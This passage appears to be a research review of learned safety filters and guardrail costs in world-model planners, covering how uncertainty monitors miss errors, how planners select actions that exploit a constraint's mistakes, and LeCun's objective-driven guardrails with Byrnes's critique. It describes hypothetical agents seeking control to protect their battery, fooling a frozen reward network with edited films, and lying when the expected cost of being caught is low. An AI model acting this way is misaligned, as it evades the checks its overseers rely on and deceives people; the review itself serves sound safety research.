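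Cao and Bansal tested ACoFi and UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built around ensemble disagreement. The car entered the zone at step 10 and collided with an obstacle under both filters. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered, so its threshold didn't adapt. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed and stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision. Across the map, the disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside.

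The earlier wall example, in which the world model replaced the crash with a parked car, shows how ACoFi's score can be zero just before a crash. The learned value is +6 both at 20 m, where the car can no longer stop, and one second later at 6 m. Before the step, Q is 6. After it, the Bellman equation takes the smaller of 20 and 6, so R is also 6. Because Q and R are equal, the score is zero, although the true value is −12. The new camera image enters the calculation only through the faulty value function, and the score can rise only once the car has hit the wall.

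Ensemble disagreement misses a different kind of error. Suppose five networks have learned from thousands of drives in which the car moves 10 cm per step. In the slippery zone the car moves 15 cm, but all five still predict 10 cm, so the disagreement is zero even though every prediction is off by 5 cm. The networks can disagree where they had little data, but here they had plenty of data about conditions that have since changed. Both scores therefore measure agreement within the learned system, either between two estimates from one value function or among networks trained on the same recordings.

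### Disagreement that fades as the error grows

Ensembles can also miss errors when the environment has not changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state space model, the type of world model used in the Dreamer family of learning systems. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks, along with an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They then had the model predict 50 steps ahead and ran the same actions in the simulator to measure how far the predicted body positions were from those in the simulator.

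When a prediction started from a familiar state, the error grew steadily while disagreement between the networks stayed low. From an unfamiliar state, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the level for familiar states, even though the prediction was still wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the predicted states drift towards regions where the model had plenty of data. The networks agree in those regions even though the real system is elsewhere. The model also overestimated rewards, apparently because the data in those regions came from successful behaviour.

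This affects a filter like UNISafe less when disagreement is high on the first step. Its value function keeps the lowest margin along a predicted path, so a high disagreement score at the start is enough to reject the path, even if the score drops afterwards. A path that starts in a familiar state and goes wrong gradually may never produce a high score. Berger and colleagues did not test a safety filter, and they describe their maps of the attractor effect as observations rather than definitive findings. They accept that disagreement is informative about single steps, so their criticism concerns long predictions.

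Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, report a similar failure in a driving simulator. They trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the latent state. Given one state with an obstacle and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time when the states came from camera images, but only 71% after the model had predicted 15 steps ahead. The predictions were losing obstacles, and the disagreement score did not reflect the loss. When the score itself was used to detect obstacles, it was right 52% of the time, about as good as guessing. The study used a single training run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

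By contrast, Hansen and Wang's warning scores tracked prediction errors well, including the score based on disagreement between random seeds. But they computed those correlations on held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, where the rules of each task had not changed and the errors clustered where data were thin. The scores also rose whenever a lot was moving in the scene, so they had to divide them by the amount of movement. The two sets of results are compatible if disagreement mainly detects missing data. Disagreement would then give little warning on a wet road that looks like a dry one.

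### Checking predictions against the camera

Cao and Bansal's own filter relies on an error the robot can observe directly, the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next camera image. This distance rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter applies adaptive conformal inference to these distances to get a radius around the next prediction, then scores the action by the lowest safety value within that radius. Suppose it predicts that the car will be 13 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where V is 0.5, and recent predictions have been wrong by up to 1 m. The car could be only 12 m away, where V is −0.5, so the filter brakes. In the slippery zone, using this radius made the filter intervene early enough to steer around the obstacle.

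Latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible, so calibration runs set a maximum radius around the prediction. The filter is most cautious at the start because it uses this maximum while it has observed few errors.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model and the failure classifier learned from 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. Under the training conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. Cao and Bansal then made the model's time steps twice or half as long as the real ones, or delayed its camera images by two or four steps. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or Nakamura and colleagues' original latent filter.

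UNISafe had the fewest failures in these changed conditions, but it left many tasks unfinished. Its disagreement score crossed the alarm threshold so often that the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled, whereas the same kind of score had been too low to prevent the car's collision. Cao and Bansal suspect that tasks with more complicated contacts and camera views produce disagreement more readily. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the original controller had never learned to resume after an interruption. Stalling is still less serious than an irreversible failure such as toppling a vase, because the arm can try again.

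The hardware test had a robot arm tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures under each of three conditions with each of four filters, 480 runs in all:

| Condition | Original latent filter and ACoFi | UNISafe | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Prevented many failures | Prevented many failures | Prevented many failures |
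| Tomato jerked out suddenly | Prevented few | Prevented many | Prevented many |
| Camera images delayed by ten steps | Much worse than in training conditions | Much worse than in training conditions | Still prevented many |

With delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. UNISafe's ensemble reacted little, probably because the delayed scenes still looked familiar.

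This is good evidence that observed prediction errors can reveal problems that the other two scores miss. However, delayed images and mismatched time steps create, by design, the gap between prediction and observation that the new filter measures. The replayed actions also did not respond to the filter's corrections, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation, and the test did not show whether any robot would have finished its task afterwards.

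Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the vase simulation, it guarantees that the error exceeds the radius on at most 38.5% of steps in at least 95% of 200-step runs. With the hardware settings, the limit is 56% of steps in at least 75% of 150-step runs. These limits are guaranteed only if the new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal note that a filter's own recovery actions can violate that condition.

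The search within the radius also relies on the learned value function V. In the wall example, V is wrongly positive throughout the approach, so checking nearby states would probably not help.

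## Why a planner tends to find the errors of a learned constraint

Most miss rates reported so far are averages over actions that someone recorded or drew at random. A planner generates many candidate actions, predicts the result of each and carries out the one with the best score. If an unsafe shortcut scores better on the task than a safe detour and the learned constraint wrongly accepts it, the planner will choose the shortcut. Unsafe actions can therefore be far more common among those the robot carries out than among those the planner considers.

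### One check or three hundred

Suppose 20% of candidate actions are unsafe, and the learned constraint wrongly accepts 2% of those. Then 0.4% of all candidates are false-safe errors. If the planner compares 300 candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.996³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The effect on the robot depends on where the constraint sits. A safety filter outside the planner checks one finished proposal. A cost inside the objective scores every candidate, and the planner searches for one that scores well on the task at a low cost. Assume that unsafe candidates always beat safe ones on the task, and that the constraint accepts every safe candidate:

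| How the robot's action is chosen | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| At random among accepted candidates | 0.5% |
| Best task score, then one check from outside | 2% |
| Best task score among accepted candidates | 70% |

When the filter sits outside the planner, the planner nearly always proposes an unsafe plan and the filter rejects 98% of these, so the robot is fairly safe but runs its backup policy most of the time. The robot keeps working if the cost is inside the planner instead, but it usually follows an unsafe plan.

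The outside filter loses its advantage if the planner submits its next-best candidate after each rejection. The robot then carries out the best accepted candidate, just as it would if the cost were in the objective. The risk depends on how many candidates the constraint evaluates before the robot acts.

If task scores were unrelated to safety, the planner would pick an unsafe action only 0.5% of the time, however many candidates it compared. Correlation between errors also lowers the average risk. Suppose the constraint accepts every unsafe candidate in 2% of scenes, perhaps because the camera doesn't show the hazard, and makes no errors elsewhere. Its miss rate is still 2%, but the planner now picks an unsafe action in 2% of scenes instead of 70%. If the errors are spread over 10% of scenes, with a miss rate of 20% in each, the planner picks an unsafe action in about 10% of scenes. In the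 affected scenes, however, failure is almost certain, and replanning doesn't help.

The maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues had similar numbers. Hazards made up 16.8% of the recorded actions, the filters were calibrated to miss 2% of hazards, and the planner sampled 300 candidates at a time. If a filter had checked all 300 with independent errors, at least one hazard would have passed 64% of the time. But the filters checked only finished proposals, and the errors of the filter on the planner's latent state were concentrated on the block.

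### Rare errors with high scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that stronger optimisation against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the true reward. A reward model is a network that scores how good an output is. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when a learned safety filter first decides which outputs the reward model may rank. They call it safety hacking when the chosen output passes the filter but is unsafe.

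The filter's average accuracy provably doesn't determine how often the planner chooses an unsafe candidate. The highest scores matter more. If 1% of candidates are wrongly accepted and score above every safe one, the chance of an unsafe choice is 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500. In a toy simulation, accepted unsafe candidates were rare and had a lower average score than safe ones, but their scores varied five times as much. The choice was unsafe 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192.

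The effect was much smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and used a separate classifier to judge which accepted responses were harmful. When a reward model called Beaver picked the best accepted response, the harmful share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%, although the responses and the filter were the same. Whether more search is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the score favours the filter's mistakes, and an engineer can't learn that by testing the filter alone.

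The theory assumes independent candidates, so it covers a planner that samples complete action sequences once and picks the best, but not one that uses early scores to decide where to search next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the second kind would amplify the errors more, but did not test this.

### A margin that covers random points but not chosen ones

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap directly in industrial design problems. An optimiser searches for the cheapest design that a learned constraint accepts, and a simulator then checks whether that design is feasible.

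One proof uses a design with two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and a true constraint of u + v ≤ 1. The learned constraint omits u and requires only v ≤ 1. Conformal calibration on random designs adds a margin of about 0.9, which covers the error in 90% of them and tightens the rule to v ≤ 0.1. An optimiser that maximises both numbers then returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, which violates the true constraint. One that minimises u and maximises v returns u = 0 and v = 0.1, which satisfies it. The violation rate can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the optimiser's objective, even though the calibration is correct in every case.

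They then tested a 90% margin on a membrane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, with 1,000 optimisation problems for each:

| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin covered 89% to 94% of random designs but hardly changed the optimiser's results. In a second study, coverage of the designs the optimiser chose fell as low as 17%. Random designs equally close to the constraint's edge were covered better in almost every run, so closeness to the edge wasn't the main problem. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the edge, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

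In a related effect that statisticians call the winner's curse, the option that looks best is often the one whose value was most overestimated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that accurate models, good calibration and evaluation on held-out data are not enough to rule it out.

### Longer searches in world models

Planners for robots usually search in several rounds. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples a batch of action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next batch around them. If one of the kept sequences has a low predicted cost because of a prediction error, the next round explores more sequences like it.

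In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran CEM with 300 sequences per round and carried out its current plan after every round. In a task where an agent had to pass through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. On average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real after 10 rounds, but only 44% was after 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

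The cause was a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions moved half as far per action as the images showed, so the model underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The validation loss had looked normal despite the mistake. Even the best score based on the predicted states ranked a failing plan and a working one correctly only 63% of the time.

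Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this failure rate was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero.

Planners that follow gradients have more trouble. They adjust the actions step by step in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance in a simulator on 50 maze problems. With gradients, the predicted distance fell but the simulator distance did not. With CEM, there was practically no gap between the two. Tian and colleagues also found no losses for CEM with that world model in a point maze.

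Both studies measured whether plans reached a goal, not whether they were safe. A robot that misses a goal can often plan again, and replanning recovered most of the losses in the task with the wall, but replanning can't undo a collision.

### Costs that a policy learns to avoid only on paper

Reinforcement learning can search against a learned cost during training instead of at each step. Many updates move the policy towards actions with high reward and low predicted cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason policies keep violating constraints during training.

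Raising the penalty doesn't necessarily help. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example in which a safe action has a reward of 0 and a true cost of 0, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The hazard never appeared in the training data, so the learned cost is 0 for both actions. Real violations cause the algorithm to keep increasing the penalty weight, but the weight multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the penalty stays at zero and the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action.

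In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed data set, so even constraint violations stay hidden until deployment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested its hazard critic on the actions its trained policies carried out and found that the critic classified a non-negligible share of the unsafe actions as safe.

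In the block-plucking experiment by Seo and colleagues, an uncertainty penalty in the offline controller's objective did not prevent enough failures. Adding the UNISafe filter outside the controller more than halved those that remained.

### Stricter constraints and shorter searches

The simplest countermeasure is a more pessimistic constraint, but it must account for the number of candidates. To reduce the 70% in the example to 2%, the miss rate for each unsafe candidate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.034%. Conformal calibration at that level needs roughly 3,000 recorded hazards instead of 49. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) makes this kind of correction when selecting among 1,000 candidate solutions, using a million test scenarios.

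Stricter thresholds also cause more needless refusals. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, lowering the miss limit from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 30% to 67% for the filter on the planner's latent state, and from 16% to 28% for the filter with a separate safety encoder. Thind and colleagues tightened their margin from 90% to 99% coverage, which protected the chosen designs for one type of learned constraint but made their objective values 20% to 26% worse. Coverage still fell short for a neural network.

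*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) calibrates the whole set of accepted decisions at once, so that with a chosen probability it contains no unsafe decision. This guarantee holds however hard a planner searches the set. An empty set would also satisfy it, so the difficulty is keeping the set large enough to be useful. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead combines a pessimistic cost estimate with a switch to a known safe policy, which earns less reward.

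Limiting the planner's search does not correct the constraint's errors. In the 300-candidate example, a planner that chose at random among the best tenth of the accepted candidates would pick an unsafe one at most about 5% of the time, but it would usually miss the best plan. Wachi and colleagues tested a rule that limits how strongly the choice can favour high scores. It reduced the amplification with Beaver, but with Skywork 8.7% of the chosen responses were harmful, compared with 6.8% when the highest-scoring response was always chosen.

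Tian and colleagues compared several remedies for CEM without replanning. The figures are success rates:

| Method | Wall | Moving a cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions kept within the recorded range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

The round-trip check uses a small network to work backwards from the predicted states to the actions that should have caused them, and penalises the plan if these differ from the planned actions. On the task with the wall, it did better than a penalty on ensemble disagreement, which reached 61% success, and it added at most 3.1% to the planning time. But the check is also a learned term in the objective. When the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success on that task fell from 76% to 65%, so the planner may have begun to find errors in the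 check as well. With planners that already had little trouble, the check did not significantly improve success and sometimes lowered it, in one case from 67% to 52%.

### Training and testing on the planner's own choices

Retraining a world model on a planner's proposals, which should expose the model's errors, gave mixed results for Agrawal and colleagues. They ran the gradient planner's action sequences in a simulator and retrained the model on the results. Success rose from 68% to 88% in the maze but didn't improve on two other tasks. Adversarial training worked better. It makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict well despite them. This raised success by 16 to 34 points on the four tasks measured by success rate, and it needed no simulator. They conclude that the planner also needs predictions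 that change smoothly with the actions, so a lack of data was not the main problem.

Thind and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they retrained an error estimate on 2,100 points that included the optimiser's choices. At equal cost, violations fell from 33% to 12% for the reactor and from 34% to 23% for the chemical plant, but only from 44% to 43% for the water network.

Their main proposal is to test the margin on the solutions the optimiser chooses. After fixing the margin, they solve 300 new problems, check every result in the simulator, and certify the margin for a risk of at most 12% if no more than 19 results violate the constraint. When they tested 22 certified margins on further problems, the highest violation rate was 5%. The eight rejected margins they tested had rates between 13% and 20%. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The certificate applies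 only to that optimiser and to problems drawn from the same source, so even a longer search requires a new certificate.

### A check outside the search

A filter that checks only the finished plan gives the planner far fewer chances to find an error in the filter, but the filter's errors still need to be unrelated to the planner's. If both rely on the same world model, a plan chosen because the model mispredicts its outcome may pass the filter for the same reason. Mootz and colleagues' separate safety encoder avoids some of this problem, since it receives the camera images directly and the planner never optimises against it.

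The drawback is that the filter interrupts work. Even with this encoder, the ball stopped short in 22% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 61% for the filter on the planner's latent state. A designer could reduce the interruptions by giving the planner the reason a plan was rejected, or by training the planner to avoid rejections. Either change would let the planner optimise against the filter, so its search could again find the filter's errors.

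## Guardrail costs in objective-driven AI, and what in them must be learned

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and co-founder of AMI Labs, proposes building safety constraints into an AI agent's planning objective. In this design, which he calls objective-driven AI, the agent predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the ones with the lowest cost. Some of the cost terms are guardrails. LeCun describes the guardrails as fixed, but they are computed from latent states, which are learned.

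### How the agent plans

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with six modules. Perception encodes sensor readings as a latent state, the actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the latent states that would follow. The cost module scores each predicted state, a short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. The cost of a state s has two parts:

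C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + …

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort such as excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery. TC is the trainable critic, a network that predicts future intrinsic costs. The configurator sets the weights u₁, u₂ and so on.

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning", to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the intrinsic costs. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) separated the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrails apply to every state on the predicted path, and to every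 level of a plan that breaks a large task into smaller ones.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive straight across a pedestrian's path at a task cost of 5, or wait at a task cost of 12. The world model predicts a collision for the first plan, so the guardrail adds 100 to its cost. The totals are 105 and 12, so the robot waits and then plans again.

LeCun considers this safer than fine-tuning a language model (training it further on examples of good behaviour). In the Harvard lecture, he assumed that each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct. The formula holds only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, so it is too pessimistic for models that check and revise their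 answers.

He has also argued that fine-tuning can't guarantee good behaviour because training covers only a tiny share of all possible prompts. An objective-driven agent would instead check the predicted consequences of each plan before acting, even in situations it wasn't trained for. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls such systems controllable and safe "by design". This is an advantage if the guardrail evaluates new situations correctly. But if the guardrail is a trained classifier, its training also covers only a tiny share of the states it may have to evaluate.

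LeCun has continued to argue against language models in recent talks. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that they are not the future of AI, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying he sees no path through them to human-level intelligence. At another event, covered in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called them useless for video and industrial sensor data. Even if he is right that agents need world models, guardrails computed on those models may still be unreliable.

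### Ways around a fixed cost

A fixed guardrail function can still lose its effect if the configurator lowers its weight. At a weight of 0.05, the plan that hits the pedestrian has a total cost of 5 + 5 = 10, less than the 12 for waiting. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including those that implement safety guardrails. Either the guardrail weights would therefore have to be fixed too, at values large enough to outweigh any gain on the task, or the planner would have to reject every plan that violates a guardrail, whatever its total cost.

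Uncertainty can have the same effect as a low weight. If the pedestrian has only a 5% chance of stepping into the robot's path, the average guardrail cost is again 5 and the robot drives on. LeCun says planning can use either the average or the worst case. The worst case still has a cost of 105, so a planner that uses it would wait. However, that planner can only consider outcomes that the world model predicts are possible.

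The guardrail also has to act early enough. Suppose the car from the earlier example is 20 m from impact at 16 m/s and can no longer avoid the crash. If its planner predicts only one second ahead, it predicts no collision, and the guardrail adds nothing to the plan's cost. The warning has to come from the critic, which is learned and serves here as the safety value function.

In LeCun's design, the agent stores states with the intrinsic costs that followed, and the critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and those costs. An agent that has never hit anyone has no recorded collisions to learn from. The critic can also train on states the world model predicted during planning, but then it inherits the world model's errors, as the latent safety filters did.

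LeCun also describes a faster mode for familiar tasks, in which a policy network trained to imitate the planner's past choices picks actions directly, without using the world model or the cost. The guardrail then influences actions only through the examples that trained the policy, so in this mode it differs little from fine-tuning.

### Three meanings of "hardwired"

LeCun's texts leave open what a hardwired cost would consist of. The 2022 paper calls the intrinsic cost hard-wired and not trainable, but its description of how the agent plans says that the world model and the cost function are learned. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) says instead that the cost function is known. The Harvard lecture lists learning cost modules as an unsolved problem. "Hardwired" could mean a formula over raw sensor readings, a classifier that engineers train and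 then freeze, or a classifier that is built into the agent but keeps learning. The choice matters a great deal for both physical rules, such as "do not hit a person", and social ones, such as "do not deceive".

**A formula over sensor readings** can evaluate the current state without learned parts. A robot can cut its motor power when a contact sensor registers too much force. A car can measure distance d with a range finder and speed v with a speedometer, then brake before d − v²/8 falls below zero. Such formulas can't distinguish people from other objects. They can forbid hitting anything, which protects people but may also stop a robot from pushing a door open.

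The formula is harder to use during planning because it requires future sensor readings, while LeCun's world model predicts latent states. He designed the model this way so it could ignore unpredictable details such as leaves moving in the wind. An engineer would have to add either a separate model of the robot's motion or a learned decoder that converts latent states into distances.

There is no usable formula for deception. "The train leaves at five" sounds the same whether it is true or false, and a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker knows it is false. A formula could enforce a cruder rule, such as requiring the agent to keep a copy of every message it sends.

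**A frozen classifier** can represent the concept "person" because engineers can train it on labelled examples. It depends on those labels, on an encoder that keeps the relevant information, and on a world model that predicts contact correctly. It can miss a person in an unfamiliar posture, and because it is frozen, it will keep doing so until engineers replace it.

A frozen classifier for deception needs far more information than a transcript contains. A labeller can see the agent say that a medicine is safe, but not whether the agent had read evidence to the contrary. The latent state would have to represent what the agent has evidence for and what the listener will come to believe, and the world model would have to predict how each sentence changes that belief. The classifier would also have to recognise methods of deception absent from its training data, such as a chart with correct numbers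 but a misleading scale.

A classifier that keeps learning can take in new examples of people and deception, but it loses the immutability that LeCun wanted as protection against drift. Its labels may also depend on the agent's behaviour. If the labels come from the people the agent talks to, anyone it deceives will label the conversation honest.

Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic, a learned part of LeCun's design, represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. But the critic learns to predict intrinsic cost, so it can learn a norm only if breaking the norm leads to some intrinsic cost later. Suppose a discovered lie displeases someone, which adds 10 units of intrinsic cost, and people discover one lie in ten. Training on squared error teaches the critic to predict the average cost of a lie, which is 1 unit. An agent that gains 2 units from a lie would then tell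 it, because the critic has learned only the expected cost of being caught.

| Meaning of "hardwired" | Do not hit a person | Do not deceive | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula over sensor readings | Can forbid contact with any object | Can't express it | None for the present; a predictor for the future |
| Frozen classifier | Can recognise people like those in its training data | Can recognise known forms, if the latent state represents beliefs | Classifier, encoder, world model, critic |
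| Classifier that keeps learning | Can add new cases | Can add new forms, but may learn from deceived people | The same parts, plus a continuing source of labels |

### A frozen cost over a changing representation

LeCun wants the world model to keep learning. After an action, the agent can compare the predicted latent state with the observed one and adjust the model, and a curiosity drive can lead the agent into situations that the model predicts poorly. If the encoder also changes, a frozen cost function receives latent states that may no longer mean what they did when it was trained.

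Suppose the latent state has two components, with the distance to a person in z₁ and the speed in z₂. Engineers freeze the guardrail as

h = z₁ − z₂²/8 ≥ 0.

At 4 m and 16 m/s, h is 4 − 32 = −28, and the planner rejects the state. Now suppose further training swaps the components, so that z₁ holds the speed and z₂ the distance. In the same situation, the frozen formula gives 16 − 2 = +14, and the planner accepts the state even though the car is about to hit someone.

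The usual training objective doesn't prevent this. VICReg, a method LeCun recommends, trains latent states to be predictable, with components that vary and are uncorrelated. If two components swap places and the networks that read them adjust, predictability, variance and correlation all stay the same. The world model still predicts correctly, so a monitor that compares its predictions with the next camera image wouldn't raise an alarm.

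A complete swap is unlikely if the network continues training from its current weights, but it could easily happen if engineers retrain from scratch. Gradual drift is more plausible, and it might move the guardrail's boundary only slightly. But either change would void the guarantee for a threshold calibrated on the old latent states, so engineers would have to recalibrate it.

A guardrail's input can also change without any further learning, because the configurator in LeCun's design primes perception to extract the information relevant to the current task. A guardrail trained while a robot delivers parcels might therefore receive a different kind of latent state when the robot washes dishes.

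Engineers could freeze the encoder together with the cost, but the agent then couldn't learn new distinctions. Hansen and Wang's world model could not predict unfamiliar tasks well until its encoder was retrained. A separate, frozen safety encoder like the one in Mootz and colleagues' maze experiment avoids this conflict when the filter can judge an action from the current images. To check longer plans, the agent would also need a world model that predicts the safety encoder's latent states.

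Another option is to freeze the labelled recordings instead of the classifier. After each update, engineers would encode the recordings again, retrain the guardrail on them and repeat the tests. This keeps the examples of what counts as a violation fixed, although the classifier may still change how it labels inputs that fall between those examples.

The physical rule could be implemented more simply. LeCun suggests adding small networks that predict known quantities from the latent state, so that the encoder keeps useful information. One of these networks could output the distance to the nearest person in metres, which a fixed formula could then use. Engineers would have to retrain this network whenever the encoder changed, but they could check its output with a tape measure, whereas there is no comparable measurement for deception.

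### Byrnes's criticism and the discussion under it

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to design the motivations of such agents, criticized the 2022 paper in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that nobody knows what to write into the intrinsic cost to make a capable agent controllable or kind.

Byrnes first argues that the drives LeCun lists, such as avoiding pain or satisfying curiosity, can give an agent reasons to seek control. An agent that wants to keep its battery charged, for example, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives, and the agent may need curiosity to learn at all.

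The second argument is about social drives, such as finding people's joy rewarding and their pain unpleasant. LeCun gives no procedure for building them, so Byrnes reconstructs one. People rate video frames on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost. In his example of how this could fail, the agent keeps people on a permanent opioid drip, and they praise it for doing so.

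Byrnes then points to two places where the agent depends on generalisation beyond its training data. The frozen network must rate scenes unlike those people labelled, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has experienced. Searching for low costs makes both problems worse, because it tends to lead the agent to both networks' errors. For example, the agent might discover that films of happy people score well with the frozen network, and then edit the films to score even better.

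A commenter objected that the cost module receives latent variables from perception and the world model, not raw video. That matches LeCun's paper. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the frozen network's generalisation problem, but saw no reason it would eliminate it. He added that labelling could become harder, because a latent state may reflect how the agent interprets a scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of these the latent state represents. He also asked how an immutable cost could work on latent variables that self-supervised learning keeps changing.

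Another commenter answered that "immutable" could mean learning very slowly. Engineers would update the cost between versions of the agent, with caution and oversight. They would also slow down the higher levels of the world model, perhaps keeping them nearly unchanged for five years at a time, so that the cost and people's understanding could keep up. This would reduce drift, but it conflicts with LeCun's aim of an agent that learns new tasks quickly. It also leaves the lower levels free to change, and a guardrail against collisions would depend on those levels. The discussion includes no experiment on how fast a frozen cost becomes wrong.

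Byrnes considers a penalty for unfamiliar plans promising in principle, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning or doing research. Barrier functions that keep robots near their data have a milder form of this problem. Byrnes sees one advantage in designs like LeCun's, which is that engineers know which part of the agent is the world model and which is the critic. If they could interpret the critic well enough, they could inspect the agent's motivations directly.

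### Gradual engineering, and the choice of values

LeCun answers such criticism by saying that safety will come from ordinary engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compared AI to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. At Harvard, he proposed solving the alignment problem through trial and error and tests in sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes do no harm. He expected AI to reach the level of a cat or a dog before human level, which would give engineers time to correct guardrails on weaker systems.

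His examples of guardrails also start from simple physical dangers, such as fire, excessive force and handling dangerous tools. This is his strongest reply for robots, because a force limit works even if the agent misunderstands everything else. But a force limit does little against deception, which requires no force.

Testing can find many errors in learned guardrails if the tests include plans the agent's own planner selects. The aircraft comparison is weaker for an agent that keeps learning, since its latent states may change after testing. LeCun also lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve.

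One way to sort the objections is to ask whether they would remain if every network were accurate in every situation:

| Objection | Remains with accurate networks? |
|---|---|
| The cost misreads latent states after an update | No |
| Edited films pass for happy people nearby | No |
| The critic underrates the cost of a novel plan | No |
| An agent seeks control to protect its battery supply | Yes |
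| People on opioids count as happy | Yes |

The first three concern learned constraints, and the robot experiments bear directly on them. The other two concern the choice of values. A perfect detector of reported happiness would still approve the opioid drip, because happiness of that kind is the wrong thing to maximise. The rule against deception raises both kinds of problem. Engineers would have to decide whether a surprise party or a poker bluff counts as a violation, and then train a classifier to apply that decision to cases they had not considered.

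LeCun points to lawmaking as a model for choosing values, describing it as a familiar way of designing objectives for people and for "superhuman entities". Legislatures write rules that constrain organisations far more capable than any individual, but they amend those rules when someone finds a loophole, and courts decide whether a new case falls under an old law. In LeCun's agent, a learned classifier would have to make that decision for each new plan the planner considered.

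## How far the robot results carry over to general agents

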